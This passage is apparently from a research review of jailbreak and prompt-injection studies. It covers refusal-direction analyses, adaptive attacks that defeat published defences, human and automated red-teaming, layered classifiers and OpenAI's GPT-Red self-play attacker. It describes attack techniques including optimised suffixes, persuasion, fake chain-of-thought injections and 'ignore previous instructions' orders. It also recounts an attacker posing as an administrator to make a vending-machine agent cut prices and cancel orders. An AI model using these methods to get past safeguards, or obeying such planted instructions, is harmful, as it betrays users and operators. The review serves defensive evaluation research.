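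Removing the direction for safety refusals nearly eliminated those refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests of several other kinds that it should decline. Changing Arditi and colleagues' direction is thus a good way to control whether a model refuses harmful requests, but the direction doesn't fully describe how the model refuses. Researchers still use it as a measuring tool. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for example, measured it in Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

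### Recognising harm without refusing

A jailbreak might work by making a harmful request seem harmless to the model, or by preventing a refusal even though the model represents the request as harmful. To distinguish these cases, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined activations in Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the end of the user's request and at the end of the formatting markers that follow it. Activations at the end of the request grouped requests mainly by whether they were harmful, while those at the end of the markers grouped them mainly by whether the model would refuse.

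To check that harmfulness and refusal were different, the researchers asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, pushing the activations in the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly". Pushing them in the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which was correct and also sounds like a refusal. These results would be hard to explain if harmfulness and refusal were a single quantity.

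Zhao and colleagues then used the harmfulness signal to classify prompts that had jailbroken each model. The table gives the share still classified as harmful.

| Jailbreak | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes | 100.0% | 91.0% | 100.0% |
| Prompt templates | 100.0% | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Persuasion | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |

GCG suffixes nearly always left the harmfulness signal in place, so on these models they seem to work by preventing the refusal. Persuasion, which rewrites a request with arguments for answering it, more often removed the signal too. The effect of templates on the signal varied by model. *HARC* (2026) also found that the harmfulness and refusal directions separate, most clearly in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. It hypothesises that some jailbreaks exploit this separation.

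These results do not fit neatly into the two categories from 2023. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, persuasion was the attack most likely to make Llama 2 and Llama 3 treat a harmful request as harmless, which looks more like a failure to generalise than competing objectives. Peláez-González and colleagues class persuasion as competing objectives because, in their view, the prompt gives the model a second goal. If that were the whole explanation, the model should still represent the request as harmful and comply anyway.

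### Do different jailbreaks work in the same way?

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) started with 25 types of jailbreak, most of them from *Jailbroken*, and focused on the ones that worked. For each type, they calculated the average change it made to a model's activations, then subtracted that change while the model processed prompts that had succeeded using other types. If two jailbreaks had nothing in common internally, subtracting the change made by one should not stop the other from working.

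Subtracting the change worked in almost every case. The prompts had all succeeded beforehand, but average success rates afterwards were between 0% and 14%, depending on the model and the type of jailbreak used. Subtracting a random change of the same size left them at 57% to 71%. The change calculated from GCG suffixes stopped every tested prompt on three of the four models, including prompts made of ordinary sentences. The effect also carried over between jailbreaks attributed to competing objectives and those attributed to mismatched generalisation.

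The experiment gives good evidence that many jailbreaks put the model in a similar internal state. It gives weaker evidence about how they do so, because each subtraction may restore the model's tendency to refuse, which would stop a successful jailbreak however it worked. Ball and colleagues also left out Base64, the main example for the mismatched generalisation hypothesis, and a similar cipher, though they included other attacks from that category.

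Ball and colleagues found that effective jailbreaks usually weakened the signal for harmfulness, which appears to contradict Zhao and colleagues' result for suffixes. The two groups may disagree partly because of where they measured. Ball and colleagues took their main measurement at the marker after the request, where Zhao and colleagues found mostly refusal. But Ball and colleagues also repeated the analysis with an average over the whole request, so the disagreement may be partly real. Another study of activations, *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, found that non-linear features of a prompt could predict whether a jailbreak would succeed and could be used to change the outcome. A method that only adds or subtracts directions could miss such features.

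The simplest reading of these studies is that jailbreaks weaken refusal in different ways. Persuasion may change how the model represents the request, while a suffix leaves that representation mostly intact and interferes with later processing.

### Testing mismatched generalisation

Peláez-González and colleagues tried to define the 2023 categories more precisely in terms of the text a model sees in training. Pretraining covers a large region of text, and the later preference data covers two smaller regions, helpful replies and harmful ones, which partly overlap. They place competing objectives in the overlap, where a reply is both helpful and harmful, and mismatched generalisation in the parts of pretraining that the preference data does not cover. Their third category, lack of robustness, covers parts of the harmful region where examples are too sparse, and a fourth covers mixed attacks.

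The taxonomy sorts published attacks and includes no new experiments. Its boundaries are hard to apply because having no examples and having too few differ only in degree, and only the developer can see the data. It attributes PAIR's success to competing objectives and TAP's to lack of robustness, even though PAIR is TAP without branching or pruning. Adding a search tree may make an attack more effective, but it gives no reason to think the target fails for a different cause.

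*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, from April 2026, tested gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on 70 prompts, ten in each of seven harmful categories. The researchers combined a comparison of good and bad replies, an expert persona, and a request for the model to rate its own answer. They argued that the model had learned to resist each technique alone but not the combinations.

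| Elements | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Comparison | 14.3% |
| Comparison and persona | 28.6% |
| Persona and self-rating | 42.9% |
| Comparison and self-rating | 71.4% |
| All three | 71.4% |

The study reports these percentages as shares of replies, but each one equals a whole number of categories out of seven, from one to five. They may therefore be shares of categories in which the attack worked, which would make the sample size seven instead of 70. If so, a difference as large as that between 14.3% and 71.4% would arise by chance about 10% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

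A more basic problem with the design is that the researchers tested only the comparison by itself, so the table cannot show that the model resisted the persona or the self-rating alone. Adding the persona to the other two elements made no difference. Competing objectives could also explain the higher rates. The study shows that some combinations worked better than one of their parts on one model, which is much less than the researchers claim in the title.

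The prefilling experiment remains better evidence that gaps in safety training cause failures, because the researchers filled the gap and the attack nearly stopped working. Mismatched generalisation is still a plausible explanation for encoded requests, the original example, but it mostly describes what the attacks look like. Zhao and colleagues' method could be used to test this explanation. If a Base64 request that gets past a model produces no harmfulness signal, the model's ability to recognise harm has not carried over to the encoding, whereas a signal would mean that the model recognised the harm but still did not refuse. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Ball and colleagues ran this test.

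### Reasoning before answering

Some newer models write out their reasoning before they reply. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to use that reasoning to consider whether a request is safe, and gpt-oss-20b was trained this way. Under the shallow alignment account, reasoning first could help because the model does not have to decide everything in the opening words of its reply. The reasoning could also give an attacker more text to influence.

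*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* takes the pessimistic view that a model has limited capacity for reasoning, so a prompt with several demanding tasks leaves less for judging safety. The researchers did not vary the amount of reasoning or compare demanding tasks with easy ones, so their results show that a model trained in this way can still be jailbroken, but not whether the reasoning helped or hurt. Tan and colleagues had a low success rate with GCG on the same model, but their search was too short to settle the question. A fair test would be to attack one model with its reasoning on and off, giving the attacker the same budget each time.

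### Jailbreaks as ordinary adversarial examples

On a rival view, explaining jailbreaks requires no special theory of safety training. Neural networks learn some rules that fit accidents of their training data, so small input changes that would not affect a person can alter the output. Image classifiers have this weakness even though they face no conflict between helpfulness and safety. On this view, a refusal is an output like any other, and a strong enough search will find an input that changes it.

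Optimised suffixes support this view best. Similar searches had misled film-review classifiers and controlled GPT-2 before anyone trained chat models to refuse, and GCG could make Vicuna produce an exact string chosen in advance. When Wollschläger and colleagues optimised suffixes to weaken a chosen internal direction, the suffixes weakened whichever direction they targeted. After Qi and colleagues trained a model to recover from harmful openings, prefilling succeeded less than 5% of the time, but GCG still succeeded on nearly a fifth of the requests.

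The view explains hand-written jailbreaks less well. People found role-play prompts without gradients, and those prompts change a request in large, meaningful ways. When Wei and colleagues reversed the rules in their refusal suppression prompt, it stopped working, which suggests that the model was responding to what the rules meant. A general sensitivity to small changes would not predict that result. It also would not predict that most of the weakness lies just after the first few tokens of a reply, or that 256 training examples remove so much of it.

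## 2025: testing defences against attackers that adapt

In Chu and colleagues' comparison, a small filter stopped random search completely, but nobody had adjusted the attack to get past it. For a developer choosing a defence, whether it would stop an attacker who knows how it works matters more than whether it stops a known attack.

A defence that stops static attacks, which are fixed in advance, can still fail against adaptive attacks, which are changed to get around it. Suppose a developer wants to keep a chatbot from naming a secret colour and blocks every message containing the word "colour". The filter scores 100% on a test set in which every prompt contains that word, but an attacker who knows the rule can avoid it by writing "shade" instead.

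Computer security has long assumed that attackers know a system's design, a principle associated with Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military ciphers. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against such attackers. They argue that most papers on defences reuse old jailbreak prompts, or run a general attack such as GCG unchanged and with a small budget. There were exceptions, such as Jain and colleagues' 2023 attempt to adapt GCG to a perplexity filter.

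### One loop for every attack

Nasr and colleagues describe every attack they used as a loop of four steps: propose, score, select and update (PSSU). They fit four families of attack into this loop: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, search and human red-teaming. GCG is their example of a gradient method, and they list PAIR and TAP among the search methods.

| Step | GCG | PAIR | Reinforcement learning | Human competitor |
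|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | Gradients shortlist token swaps | An attacker model writes a message | An attacker model writes a candidate | A person writes a text |
| Score | The program calculates each new suffix's loss | A judge reads the target's reply | A formula rates the target's response | The person submits the text and watches the result |
| Select | The program keeps the suffix with the lowest loss | The loop stops if the prompt worked | High-scoring candidates count for more | The person picks the best attempts |
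| Update | The new suffix replaces the old one | The prompt, reply and verdict join the attacker's history | Training changes the attacker's weights | The person revises the text |

PAIR fits the third step only loosely, because each of its streams produces one prompt per round, which leaves nothing to choose between. TAP fits it fully, because it keeps the ten best prompts.

Almost any trial and error would fit this scheme, so it explains little about why attacks work. It is useful in practice because an attacker facing a new defence can keep the loop and change one step, for instance by adding a filter's output to the score. Nasr and colleagues hold that a defence cannot be called robust if even one version of the loop defeats it.

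### Twelve defences and 500 people

The 12 defences use four different approaches.

| Approach | Defences |
|---|---|
| Add instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO |
| Train the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign |
| Check text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor |
| Run a check whose details the attacker is not supposed to know | Data Sentinel, MELON |

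The team tested only RPO and Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks, using requests from HarmBench. They tested the other ten defences against prompt injections. Eight of these were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark for assistants that use tools such as email, while StruQ and Data Sentinel were each tested on a simpler benchmark without tools. The study is therefore broad evidence about how researchers test defences, but only two of its cases concern jailbreaks.

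For each defence, the team chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed. In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts, a second model scored the results from 1 to 10, and the program could query the target up to 800 times. The reinforcement learning attack used a model without safety training, which made five attempts per session and ran 32 sessions for each sample. For the human attacks, the team held an online competition with 40 challenges, more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

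Automated attackers sometimes found ways to score well without defeating the defence. The researchers therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

### From near zero to above 90%

The difference is clearest for MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore planted instructions. Its developers had reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 96% of the time, and half of the successful searches needed 37 queries or fewer.

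The attack success rate was above 90% for most of the 12 defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority. Reinforcement learning succeeded on 98% of requests against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, the two jailbreak defences. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Schwinn and Geisler had also reached 100% on both released Circuit Breakers models after making three changes to the attack in the original evaluation. Their attack altered embeddings, whereas Nasr and colleagues used ordinary text.

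The AgentDojo results also depend heavily on the underlying model. This table gives the success rates of the benchmark's static attack and the adaptive search on two models, and the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed under each defence.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Ordinary tasks completed by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
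| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a defence that did nothing would have scored perfectly if tested on that model with the static attack alone.

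The search never reached 90% on GPT-5 Mini either. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would get it there, but they did not test this. They also conclude that prompt-based defences add no robustness. This fits the Gemini results better than the GPT-5 Mini results, where the attack success rate fell from 75% to 47% with Spotlighting. The search varied a good deal from run to run, so the drop may overstate the benefit.

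PIGuard was the most effective defence on Gemini, but Gemini completed little more than half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. PromptGuard, a version of the filter that had stopped random search, had little effect on either ordinary tasks or the attack.

Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time when it had no information about the defence and 95% when it had the paper and implementation details.

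### Gradients, programs and people

Nasr and colleagues, who include two of GCG's authors, call current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. Their experiments hardly test this judgement, because they ran GCG against only one defence, RPO. It succeeded on 96% of requests there, two percentage points below reinforcement learning. The judgement rests more on the field's experience that gradient searches are slow and need careful tuning.

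The evidence that people still beat automation is better, though it partly reflects how many people took part. The competitors and the automated search attempted the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on each combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. But hundreds of people could try each combination, and the search had a single run. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two combinations more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

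The organisers did not tell participants which defence, if any, they faced. Participants succeeded by reacting to the system's responses, so an expert who knew the defence might have needed fewer attempts.

The share of submissions that succeed does not reliably measure a defence's strength. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. A filter that blocks text is unlikely to make a system easier to attack, so the gap probably comes from differences in who attempted each challenge and how.

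### What an unlimited budget leaves out

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. An engineer could object that this is the wrong standard. Safe-makers rate a safe by how long it resists someone with tools, so one that lasts an hour is better than one that lasts a minute. A test that records only whether a defence eventually fails would not measure that difference.

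Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence, like encryption, can work by requiring a lot of computation to break. But they argue that breaking good encryption takes more computation than anyone can supply, while a defence that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours only delays a determined attacker.

Their data show that these defences would also have failed against an attacker limited to a modest number of queries. For each combination of model and defence on AgentDojo, the median number of queries in successful searches was between 13 and 110, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200.

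The objection is stronger for commercial products, because the provider can watch the attack happen. If it closed an account after, say, 20 flagged messages, an attack that needed 100 flagged attempts would use up five accounts. Nasr and colleagues measured success without such a penalty, and their search received the detectors' confidence scores as well as their verdicts, which a real service might not reveal.

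### Measuring effort

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, measures how much work a jailbreak takes. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines success as finding a universal jailbreak, which works across a range of malicious requests and gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. UK AISI's experts have found one for every system they tested.

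The effort needed to jailbreak a system varied widely. On one system, an expert took 10 minutes to find a publicly known weakness and use it to get answers about biological misuse. On another, released six months later, the experts had to develop a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times the effort. A test that recorded only whether a jailbreak succeeded would have given both systems the same result.

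The comparison covers only two systems in one of the best-defended subjects, and the time depends on the experts' skill, luck and experience from earlier attacks. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, put the effort at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and said that models with open weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Anyone who can download a model can remove its refusals and run it without the filters a provider would add.

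UK AISI also found almost no relationship between a model's ability and its resistance to attack. Scores on a difficult science test accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance. This supports Wei and colleagues' argument that scale alone would not fix safety training.

The best-defended products still fail, but not quickly. The New York Times article *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported in May 2026 that Davies's team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

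Another way to express effort is in money. The non-profit FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, and ran them all on four models. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one of five subject areas. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives these results from July:

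| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random search | Universal jailbreaks with expert guidance | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

Counting each attack once, 6% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert-guided ones were universal on Grok 4.5. Human judgement therefore made a large difference even when the techniques were already public.

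The zeros are limited evidence of security because FAR.AI deliberately left out more complex and expensive attacks that adapt to the target. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore passed a mostly static test. FAR.AI calls its standard a minimum and says that passing does not certify a model as secure. The dollar figures are also based on an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

Testing with only a few attacks can hide weaknesses in the same way. The security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of 17 benchmarks in December, including one for prompt injection. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and an open Nvidia model 94.3% of the time. This ranking is useful for comparing models at a fixed amount of effort, but half of Nasr and colleagues'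 successful searches on an undefended GPT-5 Mini needed 58 queries or more, so a limit of 15 would have missed most of them.

### Safeguards around the model

UK AISI attributes much of the improvement to layers of protection that companies added, some outside the model. An input classifier can block the user's message before the model replies, and an output classifier can stop the reply from reaching the user. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are one such system. Other programs look for suspicious patterns across an account's conversations so that the provider can restrict or ban the user.

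In a hypothetical example, an attack gets past the model's refusals 20% of the time, and the input and output classifiers 10% of the time each. If the three defences fail independently, the attack gets past all of them once in 500 attempts on average. But they may share weaknesses, and an attacker who can see which layer blocked an attempt can focus on defeating that layer.

Nasr and colleagues doubt that stacking detectors solves the problem. Their attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* got past every detector they tested, including several in combination, though the team thinks detectors are still useful against unsophisticated attackers. FAR.AI is more favourable towards layering and attributes the success of the two models that held up to their several independent layers. The two positions are compatible if layers make an attack slower and easier to notice without making it impossible.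 Three of the four detectors Nasr and colleagues tested were small classifiers, so the results may not carry over to the larger systems that companies run.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is the most detailed public account of testing a whole product. Starting in May 2025, UK AISI repeatedly attacked the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI fixed the problems it found between rounds. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some failures came from the product's configuration, rather than the model or the classifiers, and let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation.

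Unlike a criminal, the testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, switch off individual safeguards and use accounts that the company would not ban. They were still finding universal jailbreaks at the end of the testing, but these required sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags during development. OpenAI infers that it would probably catch and ban anyone who tried the same thing on the public service. That is plausible for one persistent account, but the testing did not measure how well an attacker could spread attempts over many accounts or practise on a different model.

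Companies continue to strengthen the model itself. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because OpenAI chose the tests, the figures are better evidence of progress between the two models than of how long Astra would withstand a sustained attack. Astra's system card describes both a check that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer work and new rounds of automated attacks.

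External classifiers cover only what their developers choose to cover. When Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 available again after the dispute of June 2026, it listed the cyber harms its classifiers were and were not designed to prevent. Classifiers have not stopped jailbreaks either. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

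### How researchers now sort attacks

The 2023 division between attacks on tokens and attacks on whole prompts has not become the standard way to classify jailbreaks. Three surveys and comparisons from 2025, one of them extended in 2026, use other criteria, as do Nasr and colleagues.

| Classification | What it sorts by | GCG | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Access to the target | White-box | Black-box | Black-box |
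| Nasr and colleagues | How the attack finds new candidates | Gradient | Search | Search |
| Chu and colleagues | What the attack starts from and how it improves | Improves through feedback | Improves through feedback | Improves through feedback |
| Peláez-González and colleagues | Which gap in training it exploits | Lack of robustness | Competing objectives | Lack of robustness |

Hong and colleagues and Nasr and colleagues still separate GCG from PAIR, but on grounds other than the kind of text the attacks produce. Hong and colleagues would class a random search over a suffix's tokens as grey-box, and Nasr and colleagues would class it as search. Both labels place it closer to PAIR than GCG is, although it produces an optimised suffix, as GCG does. Chu and colleagues group all three attacks together, and Peláez-González and colleagues group GCG with TAP.

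The terms "token-level" and "prompt-level" still accurately describe what an attack changes, but they are less useful to a defender than they were in 2023, when a perplexity filter could stop most token-level attacks and few prompt-level ones. Readable suffixes have made such filters less effective against token-level attacks, and an attacker who adapts can choose whichever kind of text the defence handles worst.

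The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft system for rating the danger of individual jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the system scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four measures: how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of task it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The first measure limits the overall rating, so a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools cannot score highly, however easy it is to discover.

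The parties to the Fable 5 dispute could have used such a scale to state their disagreement, since Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak was narrow concerns the second measure. The Forum was taking comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the ratings before then.

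## 2026: attackers trained or programmed by AI

PAIR's attacker was an ordinary language model given written instructions, and people designed GCG and its early variants. In 2026, OpenAI trained a model to attack other models, and another team had coding agents write new suffix optimisers. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues had found that people could still beat automated search. Some of the newer attackers did better than people on at least one kind of test.

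### Reasoning models as attackers

*Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) tested whether reasoning models, which plan before they reply, could jailbreak other models without special training. Four of these models attacked nine targets in ten-turn conversations, using 70 harmful requests. The researchers gave each attacker a request and instructions, then left it to work alone. The targets could see the whole conversation, so an attacker could approach the request gradually, as Crescendo does.

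The study reports an overall success rate of 97.14%. This means that 68 of the 70 requests received the highest harm score at least once, from any attacker on any target. With 36 pairings and ten turns in each conversation, a request had up to 360 chances to succeed. The rate varies widely when the attackers and targets are counted separately:

| Attacker | Target | Requests that received the highest score |
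|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | Any of the nine | 97.14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Any of the nine | 90% |
| Qwen3 235B | Any of the nine | 12.86% |
| Any of the four | DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Any of the four | Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.86% |

The researchers argue that reasoning is essential to the attack. When they used DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as the attacker on some of the requests, only four of 900 replies received the highest score. But this result comes from a single model, and reasoning is not enough on its own. Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, often revealed its plan to the target, or mixed up its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. The attackers mostly used persuasive techniques listed in their instructions, so the researchers still supplied much of the strategy.

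In the preprint *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025), Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which more capable models become better at undermining the safety training of others. Their results are good evidence that such attacks now take little skill, but weaker evidence that target models are falling behind, since Claude 4 Sonnet resisted the attacks on 68 of the 70 requests. The models tested are also fairly old, since the preprint came out in August 2025.

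In a small test of a simple defence, the researchers added a fixed reminder to every message, telling the target to refuse if the conversation had moved towards something harmful. Only five of 900 messages from DeepSeek-R1 then drew a reply with the highest score. The researchers did not redesign the attack to get around the reminder or measure whether it made the targets less helpful.

### From chatbots to agents

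By 2026, much of the research on attacks had moved from chatbots to agents, models that browse the web, read email, edit files and run code for a user. Ten of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested in 2025 were already aimed at prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads. An agent that follows those instructions might send the user's files to a stranger, whereas a jailbroken chatbot gives its user a forbidden answer.

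OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described the company's browser agent as a more valuable target because it can click and type in a user's browser. The agent's job also requires it to read text written by strangers. Nikhil Kandpal, an OpenAI researcher quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), said agents increase both the number of possible attacks and the damage they can do.

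Agents also change how researchers judge an attack. A program can often check whether an agent sent a message or deleted a file, which is more reliable than asking a language model whether an answer is harmful. But attackers have many different goals. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) pointed out that no single grader could cover them all, and that this had made prompt injection hard for earlier automated methods.

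### Training an attacker and its defenders together

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained mainly for prompt injection. Some of the team had worked on earlier token-level attacks, including Chuan Guo, who helped design GBDA. OpenAI started with a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained it further with reinforcement learning, using about as much computation as it had used for the same stage of its recent GPT-5 models.

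The method is self-play, in which an attacker and several defenders train at the same time. In an invented example, a user asks an assistant to compare kettles, and the attacker can rewrite one customer review on one of the pages that the assistant will read. Each round has five steps:

1. The training program chooses a task, a defender and a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text. It also gives the attacker a goal, such as getting a particular kettle recommended.
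2. The attacker drafts a review, tries it on the defender, sees what happens and revises it.
3. The attacker submits a final version. If it breaks the rules, for example by changing the page outside the review, the attacker gets no reward.
4. The defender carries out the task with the final version in place.
5. The program scores both models and adjusts their weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

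A simplified version of the rewards, with invented numbers, shows why the two sides are not exact opposites:

| What the defender does | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends the planted kettle | 1 | 0 |
| Ignores the planted text and compares the kettles properly | 0 | 1 |
| Refuses to compare any kettles | 0 | 0 |

If the defender were rewarded only for resisting attacks, it could learn to refuse every task.

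Wallace and colleagues describe GPT-Red's access to the defender as black-box, but it often receives the defender's token probabilities as well as its replies, which Hong and colleagues would class as grey-box access. GPT-Red can sometimes also inspect the full record of the defender's actions, and an outside attacker might have neither this record nor the probabilities.

In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as Perez and colleagues' question-writer had in 2022. OpenAI therefore trained the attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses. In a test with nine, attacks found on one defender did not always work on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker was adapting to each defender.

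During self-play, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new type of attack and fell as the defender learned to resist it. The early attacks were simple orders to ignore previous instructions. A later type, the "fake chain of thought", imitates a reasoning model's intermediate reasoning so that the target treats the attacker's conclusions as its own. This resembles prefilling, which also passes off an attacker's words as the model's.

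OpenAI's researchers believed this attack was new when GPT-Red found it. A second team told MIT Technology Review that it had developed a very similar one around the same time, for a contest that OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI says GPT-Red found its version before the other team first wrote about theirs.

Training the attacker also produced better defenders. In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against a fixed model that wrote attacks without testing them, a fixed model that could test them, and an attacker trained through self-play. The defender trained through self-play improved fastest and was the most robust on held-out tests.

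Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* why an attacker can be hard to train. A safety-trained target refuses nearly every early prompt, so these prompts all earn a reward of zero and the attacker cannot learn which came closest. They therefore start with a version of the target that rarely refuses and restore its refusals in stages. Self-play may have a similar effect, because the defenders are easier to beat before they have learned to resist.

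### GPT-Red against people

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people by rerunning scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection competition, which GPT-Red had not trained on, in its own copy of the test. According to *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's post announcing the model, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

Part of this lead comes from testing drafts on the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote attacks without testing them, and much better once it could test and revise them. GPT-Red still succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 when both made the same number of test calls, so its special training also helped.

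The comparison used scenarios that the competition's organisers had written, so it did not measure who was better at inventing new ones. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, and people may find types of attack it would miss. Nasr and colleagues' competition covered different defences and models, so the two results do not contradict each other.

OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then attacked the real agent by posing as a trusted administrator. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order another item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel a customer's order. This shows that an attack developed in a simulation can work on a real product, although GPT-Red had a description of the system and a close copy to practise on.

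### Using the attacks as training material

In 2023, Jain and colleagues could not easily generate new attacks throughout a model's training, because GCG might take hours to find one suffix. A trained attacker makes this more practical, since most of the computation happens beforehand. OpenAI used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. It had used earlier versions of the attacker in training since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the announcement.

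For one of its tests, OpenAI ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out whole datasets and the entire area of agents that write code. These are the company's own results for GPT-5.6:

| Test | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red's attacks in the competition scenarios | Under 4% |
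| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | About 4% |
| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Under 23% |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and areas | From 11% to just under 50% |

The improvement over older models is large. Fake chain-of-thought attacks had succeeded about 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, and the strongest attacks more than 90% of the time on GPT-5. But the table also shows that the result depends heavily on the test. OpenAI says that ambiguous tasks and grading errors sometimes make a perfect score impossible, so the highest rates are probably somewhat too high.

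OpenAI uses "direct prompt injection" for a user's own message that tries to override the developer's instructions, for example by getting a model to reveal a secret PIN. The lowest figure, 0.05%, is therefore weak evidence of how often text planted by third parties would succeed. It is also a rate per attempt, not per request. If every attempt independently had a 0.05% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once about 39% of the time.

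GPT-5.6 also resisted all but one of the attacks that people wrote for the 2025 competition, and OpenAI says that one was graded wrongly. However, those attacks predate GPT-5.6, so this is a static test of the kind that Nasr and colleagues criticised.

OpenAI reports that the training did not reduce GPT-5.6's other abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests.

GPT-Red's training also covered jailbreaks. A judge rates how close a reply comes to the most harmful possible answer, and the attacker tries to raise the score while the defender tries to lower it. The program rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and ask only for a translation, since the attacker would learn nothing new from the reply. But GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, images and multi-turn attacks than on other tasks. MIT Technology Review also describes it as weak at attacks that need a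 back-and-forth conversation, the kind that Hagendorff and colleagues' reasoning models used.

### Learning during a single attack

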